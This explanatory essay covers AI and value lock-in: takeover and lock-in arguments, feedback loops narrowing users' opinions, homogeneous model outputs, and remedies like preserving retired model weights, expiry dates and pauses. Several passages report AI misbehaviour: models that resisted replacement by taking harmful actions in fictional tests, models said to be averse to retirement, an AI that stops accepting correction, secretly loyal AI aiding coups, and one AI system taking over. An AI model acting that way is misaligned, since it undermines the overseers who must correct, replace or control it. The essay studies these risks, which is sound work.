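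Uncertainty about *r* makes very long-lasting effects more likely than the average rate would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is one in a billion. At the average rate of 0.9%, an effect would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. But its actual chance is about 10%, because it would almost certainly last that long if the lower rate is the true one. A sceptic therefore has to be very confident that extreme stability is impossible, not just unusual.

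Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to make long-term action harder to justify. MacAskill expects the rate to fall, perhaps through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for only ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those 20 to prepare for the next 40. He gives no failure probabilities, but if the government had a 10% chance of losing control in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on, its chance of never losing control would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. The first decade would be as risky as in the top row of the table, but the risk per year would then fall about fourfold with each new period.

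If the chance of failure stayed at 10% in every period, the government would eventually fall, though it would have a 17% chance of surviving the first 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. Its long-term survival depends on whether each success makes the next one easier. National constitutions provide little evidence of such an effect, since their risk of ending falls only slightly with age. But their authors couldn't use one decade in power to build more loyal officials for the next.

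If MacAskill is right, a set of values could reach the point of no return well before anyone has the technology to make them permanent. He thinks the American founders' liberal values may already have reached it. Those values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries, and would last much longer if the United States led the world to AGI and built them into the institutions that followed.

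### From possible to likely

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. An event that moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21% would remove about a third of the variance. A one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely, with no change otherwise, would remove the same share on average. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

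He gives several reasons for it. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, under one definition of AGI. He thinks AGI would probably lead to very rapid technological progress, which would frighten those in power and give them a reason to secure their position. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and rulers who expected to live for centuries would have even more to gain. A group might also want to lock in good values because it feared someone else would lock in bad ones.

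In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gives a more general reason to expect lock-in. A society has to keep avoiding lock-in indefinitely, but a few years under a government that wants it might be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of entering a locked-in state is 0.1% a year, lock-in will probably happen within a thousand years and almost certainly within five thousand.

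This argument works only if the yearly chance of lock-in doesn't shrink towards zero. A society might get better at preventing lock-in, as MacAskill's world government gets better at holding on to power. Finnveden and colleagues would also count permanent success at this as a kind of stability, though not the kind Karnofsky fears.

Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, describes the discussion of lock-in as one of the weakest points in that argument and his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He still considers lock-in a serious possibility, but thinks most of his case for taking advanced AI seriously would hold without it. Much more careful work has gone into the argument that lock-in is feasible than into forecasts of how likely it is, and someone could reasonably accept that argument while giving lock-in a far lower probability than MacAskill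 does.

### Do immortal things stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it tends to deteriorate as programmers keep altering it.

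Companies are a poor comparison in one respect, because they consist of people who leave, retire and disagree, and no company can restart its founder and ask her to check the latest decision. Software is a closer comparison. Programmers change it because they want new features or because the systems around it have changed, but an old copy stays exactly as it was. An institution could consult an old copy of an AI to judge a few important cases each year. It couldn't easily use an old copy to replace an AI engineer halfway through a ten-year project, because the engineer has to remember what it has learned. Hanson's objection is therefore weak when applied to stored values, but fairly strong when applied to an institution that has to keep working in a changing world.

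He also argues that nobody has shown how one power would come to rule everyone. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is Nick Bostrom's, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson thinks this unlikely. MacAskill replies in effect that a small lead could become decisive if growth became fast enough. If every country's power doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.4 times as powerful as its rival. If power doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as powerful. But the rival might copy the technology, steal it or attack before it fell too far behind, so even very fast growth wouldn't guarantee a takeover.

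Competition is a more serious problem for permanence. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most causes of instability, including death, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling large populations, but he is less sure it would stop societies from attacking each other. A rigid institution would be at a disadvantage against a rival that kept learning. As with Dafoe's competing states, a rival that grew even slightly faster could eventually overtake an institution with a huge lead.

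Finnveden and colleagues reply that an AI system's final goals needn't affect its competence. A system devoted to a particular religion could be just as good at building factories as one whose only goal was power, so competition would do little to favour either. They may be right about the goals, but the methods for preserving them, such as resetting workers, testing them repeatedly and banning certain ideas, would slow an institution down. It could sustain much of this only after it had defeated its rivals or reached a firm agreement with them. Even then, Hanson expects it to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which would make the lock-in extremely long but not permanent.

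Competition alone could also make values permanent if it eventually selected the fittest ones, as Hanson thinks it might in a stable universe. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of digital beings who do little except work, fight and gather resources. The values in such a future would persist, but they would not be contingent on earlier choices.

### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

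People who doubt that early choices matter also hope that moral reflection will lead people with different values to agree. Suppose that a Christian, a Confucian and a utilitarian would all agree after reflecting for ten thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, nobody could lock in a wide range of values while remaining open to moral arguments. Only institutions that refused to think about certain questions would keep their original values.

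This objection is much stronger against institutions that want to reflect than against those that don't. A dictator can avoid critics entirely, and MacAskill notes that people who seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic or sadistic. Even sincere reflection may reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. For example, if someone's first change to her own mind is to give herself a permanent wish to obey a religious teacher, she will probably keep obeying him however long she thinks. There is also no direct evidence on whether ideal reflection converges, because no society has reflected freely for nearly long enough to show it.

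### Losing influence without a takeover

Values might also become fixed by accident, without anyone wanting to make them last. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematical models and simulations to study how social norms might change when people often use AI. They warn that aligning AI systems with one set of values, without letting the systems adapt as society changes, risks locking those values in. This could happen without a dictator if developers treated today's norms as final.

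Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more radical possibility, in which people lose control of society without any group of people or machines planning it. They argue that governments and markets serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies have to attract workers and please customers, and governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

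If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors. Wages would shrink, and consumers would have less influence over what the economy produced. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might try to protect human jobs, but the richest companies could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to influence the future at all, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

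*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that human workers will probably first compete with teams of people and AI assistants rather than with machines alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values while people still seem to be in charge.

This scenario doesn't fit neatly with the argument of Finnveden and colleagues, because nobody stores a set of values or builds an institution to protect them, and the resulting society might keep changing quickly. But human values could be permanently excluded. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says this requires both that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation and that they have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Evidence that people are handing over decisions supports only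 the first condition.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he finds gradual scenarios implausible because they leave out resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He thinks people would notice the change, argue about it, organise and fight, perhaps well before AI systems could replace them. He expects major social conflict and many more turning points than a smooth decline would have.

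Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But the resistance he has in mind also depends on people being useful. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a revolution often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of power. Resistance would therefore be much more likely to succeed while factories and armies still needed people than afterwards.

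## Are today's AI systems already narrowing values?

AI has not yet made people dispensable. If today's systems are narrowing values, they are doing it less visibly, through the answers they give hundreds of millions of people. Most of these answers come from large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### Four early choices

A developer first chooses the text to train a model on. In *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, the political scientist Carl Öhman describes this data as the accumulated remains of the past and fears that AI will let the past rule the present. He thinks this would be harmful even if the data were perfectly fair, because people would lose some of their capacity to begin something new. His worry is philosophical and doesn't rest on a measured effect. The record also contains plenty of dissent,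 such as the pamphlets abolitionists wrote against slavery.

The developer then trains the model further to align it. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which such training moved models' opinions towards those of liberal, richer and more educated people, and further from those of older and religious people. Developers also write down principles for their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", and OpenAI has a "Model Spec". Both documents set out goals, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts between them.

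The other two choices are who controls the principles and how many models the public relies on. The companies can rewrite their principles whenever they like, while a user who dislikes them can usually only complain or leave. If one model dominates, a moral mistake in it would reach nearly everyone.

### A model that learns from the people it teaches

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) explain how a language model might lock in beliefs without anyone intending it. The model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them, which makes them more confident. Its developer then trains the next version on what those users now say. Users don't realise that the model's opinion comes partly from them, and the developer doesn't account for the model's effect on users, so both count the same evidence twice.

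In the mathematical version, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

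Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate is certain to approach the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and certain not to if it is more than 1. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.05. One unit of confidence in the AI's announcement adds 0.05 units to each person's confidence, and the AI then adds 0.05 of each person's gain to its own, so 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 units come back. Each round returns a quarter of the previous one, and new measurements eventually outweigh the feedback. If both weights are 0.2, 4 units come back, then 16, and more than 1,000 after five rounds. The feedback grows faster than new measurements can correct it, so the earliest measurements determine what everyone believes from then on, much as early arrivals determine the outcome in Arthur's model.

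With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. But they add that people usually trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, so a system with millions of users would not automatically cross the threshold.

This result rules out reaching the exact truth, but the final error could be small. In the example with weights of 0.2, the shared belief averages the whole group's early measurements, so if people's errors are independent, it would typically end up less than a tenth as far from the truth as a single measurement. Lock-in does more harm when most people start with a mistake that later experience would have corrected, as when most free people accepted slavery. The people in the model also never talk to each other, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how much fact-checking, or AI knowledge from other sources, would weaken the loop.

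They next ran simulations in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for the young. Another copy played an expert, who read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views, following instructions about how far to trust the expert. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions on it started in two groups, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds almost all of them were near 0.9. Opinions on every topic ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs.

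The mathematics doesn't explain why the groups moved to the extremes, since people who only averaged their own opinions would have stayed near the middle. One possible reason is a bias in the language model that simulated every participant. The simulated people also got no new evidence. Their agreement therefore shows that such a loop can remove disagreement among copies of one program, but it is weak evidence about real users.

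### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts branching into more specific ones. Two concepts are far apart if only a very large branch contains both. Diversity ranges from 0 for a set of identical concepts to 1 for a set of completely unrelated ones. The main tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics and religion.

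| Test | Result for these concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend when a new version replaced an old one | Downward at all three replacements |
| The same heavy users before and after replacements | Diversity fell, but chance could explain it (*p* = 0.07) |

The third test matters most to the hypothesis. If new versions strengthen the loop because OpenAI has trained them on more recent human data, diversity should start falling faster, or rising more slowly, when a new version arrives. Most other influences change gradually, so they shouldn't produce a sudden bend in the trend then. But the test covers only three replacements, and results for the last GPT-3.5 one were inconsistent under other measures of diversity. Among the heavy users, all six versions of the test estimated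 a downward bend, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as "partially supporting" the hypothesis because they couldn't rule out every other cause and aren't certain why diversity dropped when new versions arrived. The evidence is also limited because WildChat records what people typed, not what they believed. Someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion without changing her faith. A randomised experiment would be much more convincing. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run one, and suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

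### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine each person having their own AI assistant, instead of one AI that serves everybody. The main danger in their model is that people adapt too slowly when the world changes.

In the model, a person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that best suit current conditions, and it moves as technology and society change. In the standard version, a person moves 5% of the way towards that point at each step by learning from experience, 5% towards their friends' average values, and 10% towards the assistant's estimate of their values, plus a small random amount. The assistant's estimate moves 10% of the way towards the person's actual values. Since the estimate is always slightly out of date, the assistant pulls the person back towards their past values.

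Tomašev and colleagues use α for the assistant's pull and λ for how fast it updates its picture. If conditions change steadily, someone without friends ends up (α + λ)/(0.05λ) steps behind. The same equations give the last column of the table.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Lag behind steady change | Time to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 steps | 14 steps |
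| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 27 steps |

A stronger pull always makes the lag worse, but faster updating removes much of the harm. With λ at 0.1, the assistant's picture settles 10 steps behind the person no matter how strong the pull is, so someone 120 steps behind the world finds the assistant just as agreeable as someone 40 steps behind, and has no more reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery would make it harder to escape.

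They also simulated an assistant that weakens its pull when its user falls far behind. After a sudden change, this lets the user catch up quickly, whereas a strong, fixed pull leaves them near their old values. But the assistant also has to update its picture of the user faster, or the old picture will draw the user back once the pull returns to normal.

Society as a whole could change more slowly if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose laws and customs move 5% of the way towards the average person's values at each step. Without AI, they change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. If λ is 0.1, that fraction drops to a third with an AI pull of 0.1 and to a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

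These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that conditions change for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that kept users close to their old values might protect people if society started to abandon human rights. An assistant that kept Germans in 1933 close to their values of 1928 might have done some good. The finding that any fixed pull is harmful also follows largely from how they define the assistant, which has information only about its user's past. A real assistant could tell people about new conditions and help them adapt sooner.

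The "value lock-in" in this model is also mostly a delay. If conditions change once and then stay the same, the person always reaches the new values eventually. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so it can't predict whether the delay would be a month or a decade. Its population also never changes, and Tomašev and colleagues say their results apply only within a generation.

When the model is extended so that a developer's written principles influence everyone, different communities become more alike even if they have little contact with each other. Having several developers with different principles can remedy this only if their AI models give different answers.

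### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and used these to score how similar each pair of answers was, with 1 as the maximum. Each model answered every request 50 times, and in 79% of cases its answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

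Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect to explain, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a rough guide to the scale.

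The river metaphor is at least partly a product of the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in about 80% of answers from 15 newer models, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Neither group gave people the same task, and people might also choose a river most of the time. Tomašev and colleagues mention a 2025 study that surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses. This is better evidence of narrowness than the metaphors are, because it compares models directly with the public and is more closely related to values.

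Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different instructions reliably make a model's answers more varied. Users can therefore often still get the missing variety, but only if they think to ask for it. Most people probably accept the default, as they did with cookies.

### The pull of early training

If a model learned bad habits from its original training text, its developer can try to correct them with further training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to keep the patterns from their original training and can drift back to them when trained again. The more thoroughly a developer had aligned a model, the faster it returned to those patterns. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the usual explanation that there is far more original text than alignment material.

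This makes the choice of training text look more lasting, because values a model absorbs from billions of pages may survive later attempts to remove them. It also suggests that a developer's written principles are less lasting, since further training can undo them. In both cases, the evidence is about changing an existing model. A developer who is unhappy with the text a model learned from can choose different text and train a new model, which is expensive but routine.

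### Principles and models keep changing

So far, none of these early choices has stayed fixed for long. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023 as a list of short principles, some of which came from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer one that relies more on judgement and less on strict rules. Tomašev and colleagues think this approach should, in principle, work better in new circumstances. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times since.

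Models change even faster. OpenAI's first two versions of GPT-3.5 in WildChat came out three to four months apart, and its last two versions of GPT-4 there less than three months apart. A flaw in one version probably couldn't last for generations unless something carried it into the next.

But if Qiu and colleagues are right, frequently replacing models may make things worse, because each new version learns from people the last one influenced, and so keeps the loop going. Also, only the companies can easily revise the written principles. Their position is like that of the ruling council that could repeal its laws tomorrow, except that the companies have been changing their principles.

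Customers can usually switch easily too, as Narayanan and Kapur explain in *Up the Stack* (2026). At least three companies offer models of similar quality, and software tools let a business redirect its requests from one to another. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that as many as seven developers may end up sharing the lead. In July 2026, Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had doubled its share of use in six months on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, since the platform is designed for that, but other businesses also seem to be avoiding reliance on a single developer. A chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) shows the share of large firms using three or more families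 of models rising from 68% to 81%.

Switching to another AI system gives people some protection if a company adopts principles they dislike, but much less if the developers have made similar choices. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 would have changed company, country and price, but might still have seen time described as a river.

### Will it stay easy to leave?

Narayanan and Kapur expect switching between AI products to become harder. Companies that sell nearly identical models have to compete on price, which leaves little profit to repay the trillions of dollars that investors are putting into AI. Developers therefore have a strong reason to sell products that customers can't easily replace.

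An AI assistant used in an office for two years may hold the office's documents, past conversations and customised procedures. A new assistant would start without them, even if its model were just as good. Long contracts and prepaid credits make switching more expensive. Workers may also forget how to do a task unaided while becoming expert in one company's tools. Narayanan and Kapur think the strongest lock-in would come from AI "digital workers" that join every team and learn things nobody has written down. Unless a company could transfer that knowledge, it effectively couldn't replace them.

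People also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and the company brought it back. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users' attachment delayed the model's replacement by about six months, but the company made the final decision.

Big Technology raises another possibility, that developers might keep their best models for their own products instead of selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, and withholding the models would cost developers a lot of revenue. If they did it anyway, customers could still switch, but fewer independent businesses could build products with different values on top of the best models.

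Narayanan and Kapur write mainly about businesses and profits, and dependence on a supplier doesn't by itself lock in anyone's values. The supplier can still change its model, for better or worse, while its customers stay. Higher switching costs would mainly shift the power to decide from users to the supplier. The wording of the supplier's principles, and who may revise them, would then matter much more than they do today.

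### From years to centuries

The evidence makes it fairly likely that language models give less varied answers than people would, and that those answers match the opinions of some groups more closely than others. There is weaker evidence on whether users' own values have narrowed. WildChat covers one year, and its results conflict. Even a clear narrowing over that year might have reversed in the next, especially if people grew tired of the same ideas.

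Whether such an effect could last for centuries depends on how much of it passes from each model to the next. Suppose developers replace their models once a year. If each replacement keeps 90% of an early bias, about 0.003% of the bias remains after a century. If each keeps 99%, about 37% remains, and at 99.9% about 90% does. The bias could also grow if the feedback between models and people is strong enough. No study has measured how much bias each model passes on, and a small error in that figure would greatly change the forecast.

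The figure could be high even though each model is short-lived. If the plough research is right, families have passed beliefs about women's work from parent to child for hundreds of years. A bias could likewise outlast the model that introduced it if people adopted it and later models learned it from them. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow particular opinions through several generations of models and users. The companies have most of the old models and conversation records needed for this.

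## How could choices be kept open, and what should be fixed on purpose?

If the companies delete their old models, nobody will be able to trace an opinion across several model generations. Keeping the models is one way to preserve a choice for later. Other remedies preserve different things and require more people to cooperate.

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
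| Storing retired AI models | The models, though not public access to them | Storage and security | One company |
| Designs that are cheap to correct | The ability to switch after a mistake | Often a higher price | Whoever pays for the technology |
| Open standards | Products that can replace each other | Slower changes to shared rules | Competing companies |
| Expiry dates | A regular occasion to reconsider a rule | Good rules may lapse | A legislature, or the parties to a treaty |
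| Parallel experiments | Working examples of other ways to live | Some people live under bad rules | Societies that tolerate each other |
| Limits on concentrated power | The ability to resist or replace a ruler | Slower decisions | Governments, armies and AI companies |
| A long reflection | Most options, until people understand them better | Centuries of delay | Nearly everyone |

### Keeping retired models

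In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily in its own work from then on. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no other AI developer go as far.

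Storing a model's weights costs little, but the cost of running models for the public rises roughly in proportion to how many are offered, so Anthropic still withdraws old ones. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice before requests to a model fail, according to its *Model deprecations* page in December 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it kept that model available to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026, but did not promise to do the same for others.

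The archive protects the models from destruction but leaves Anthropic to decide who may use them. It also depends on Anthropic's survival, since a successor might not honour the promise. Independent institutions could hold extra copies, though each copy would make a dangerous model easier to steal. Weights also don't preserve the community that used a model, much as Mohist doctrine survives in the *Mozi* but no Mohists remain to practise it.

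Some critics want more than storage for retired models. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), written for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight argues that many models are averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them anyway may make later models less aligned. Anthropic also cites safety as a reason for its promise, because some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

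### Designs that are cheap to correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer options that are inexpensive to correct or undo and whose faults show up quickly. He distrusted technologies such as nuclear power, which come in large units, take years to build and need a lot of specialised infrastructure.

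Suppose a country can buy one large power station for 1,000 or ten small ones for 110 each, and either design has a 30% chance of a flaw that makes it useless. If the country buys the large station, it discovers the flaw only after spending 1,000, so the expected waste is 300. If it buys small ones, it discovers the flaw after the first two and can stop there, having spent 220. The expected waste is 136, from a 30% chance of losing 220 and a 70% chance of paying 100 more than the large station would have cost. The small stations are the better choice if the chance of a flaw is above about 11%.

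Even a small design can become hard to change. The browser cookie was tiny and took almost no time to introduce, but an industry came to depend on it. In such cases, it helps if people can replace one part of a system without replacing everything attached to it.

Open standards can help keep choices open. MCP, for example, is a public standard for connecting AI models to other software. *Nothing Lasts Forever* reports that since July 2026 its rules have required at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, far longer than the notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. A business can therefore change its model and keep its connections. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies that write their own software with AI also keep this freedom, because their code is portable, while companies that buy finished software may become more dependent on the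 seller.

But a standard keeps open only the choices it covers. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of ad blockers, which use public lists of things to block. After Google changed its rules for Chrome extensions, the lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. The paper calls this "nested re-embedding": after critics open one decision to challenge, a company with enough control moves the real decision to a technical level that their reform doesn't reach. Users can still switch to Firefox, so they still have a choice about what to block. A rival browser that people use probably protects that choice better than the published lists do.

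Developers could also make the values they give AI systems easy to update. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this because, in their model, a fixed target holds people to their past. William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He would like AI systems to be unsure which morality is right and to want whatever turns out to be good. An AI with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about ethics might find its own error, while one with slightly wrong values would probably want to keep them.

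MacAskill doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable moral judgements and no political controversy. Such systems could also be unsafe, since an AI that revises its own values may stop accepting human correction. Making the AI always accept correction would avoid that risk, but the AI would then be only as good as the people in charge of it.

### Expiry dates and short pauses

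In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. He had calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any moment would die within that time. Madison replied that a government that regularly lapsed would be unstable, and that the living owe something for the improvements the dead left them.

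MacAskill proposes a milder version, in which major new laws and institutions would need reauthorisation after, say, 20 years. If digital minds think much faster than people, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. He thinks such limits would be especially useful where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space. His example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

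Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress did let its ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004. An expiry date makes it easier for opponents to end a law, because they only need to block its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it.

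Expiry dates are a poor way to protect rules that are too important to lose. If legislators vote on a rule every 20 years and have a 90% chance of renewing it each time, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten votes. That risk might be acceptable for a rule about mining asteroids, but not for the ban on slavery.

Short pauses apply the same idea to the development of a technology. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill imagines the leading country in AI stopping frontier development for one month. By the end, decision-makers might see that they need another month, and later several more. Similarly, a global convention could spend a month writing a constitution that lasts a year, and then renegotiate it. He argues that a country is much more likely to accept a month's delay than a ban lasting decades, and would know more each time it decided.

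One reader, Oscar D, agreed but worried that opponents would resist even a short pause if its supporters openly hoped to extend it. Another, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in. He also noted that rulers who gain power usually still want to keep it, whereas people who reflect may change their minds about reflecting, so there is less reason to expect one pause to lead to a longer one.

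Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to change its staffing and technology. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. A single company can therefore pause, even at some disadvantage to itself. But Anthropic is using the time to improve safety and security, which is a much narrower task than deciding what values should guide the future.

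### Rival societies and limits on power

People can also learn about values by watching other societies try different ones. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and the US Constitution guaranteed it in 1920. By then, opponents elsewhere had to explain why the disasters they predicted hadn't happened where women already voted. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommends more political experiments of this kind, and Robin Hanson, who disputes much of the book, agrees.

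Experiments need some limits, because the people living under a bad rule may be unable to leave. The freedom of American states to differ also let southern states keep slavery and, later, segregation. A society that suppresses complaints also hides the results of its experiment, so outsiders learn little from it.

Experiments would end if one group took control of everyone. MacAskill draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which warns that a leader could make AI systems loyal to himself or give them secret loyalties. MacAskill suggests training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. He also wants democratic allies of the United States to strengthen their role in making advanced chips, so that no single country dominates. These measures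 may slow decisions, and he admits that some could worsen an arms race.

MacAskill also considers an argument for concentrating power. Suppose the future will be excellent only if people get five moral questions right. If five separate groups each decide one question and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, all five succeed about 8% of the time. A single ruler with a 50% chance of getting all five right would be much more likely to bring about an excellent future, even if he got everything wrong the other half of the time.

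The argument depends on being able to find such a ruler. If his chance is only 5%, the five groups do better, and people are bad at judging who is wise, especially when judging themselves. MacAskill adds that plans that benefit others meet less resistance than attempts to take their share. A mistaken ruler would also have no rivals to show him a better answer.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

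In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. He compares aiming for viatopia to giving a teenager a good education before she knows what she wants to do.

He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look terrible to later readers, and solving problems one at a time offers little guidance when many arrive together, such as when a government must choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of possible futures, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

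The list is more useful than the definition, since nobody can observe whether a society is on track for a future that nobody can yet describe. The items can also conflict. MacAskill wants to preserve options but also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn.

The long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted, is one version of viatopia. The Global Priorities Institute describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there. It would then reflect before doing anything irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, and only afterwards try to achieve its full potential.

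Supporters of a long reflection think that humanity could lose little even from a very long delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is only 0.001% of that time. The delay would also give humanity quasi-option value, which is the benefit of learning more before making an irreversible choice. But if there were a 1% chance that the reflection never ended, and this lost nearly everything a better future could offer, the expected loss would be about a thousand times larger than the loss from the delay.

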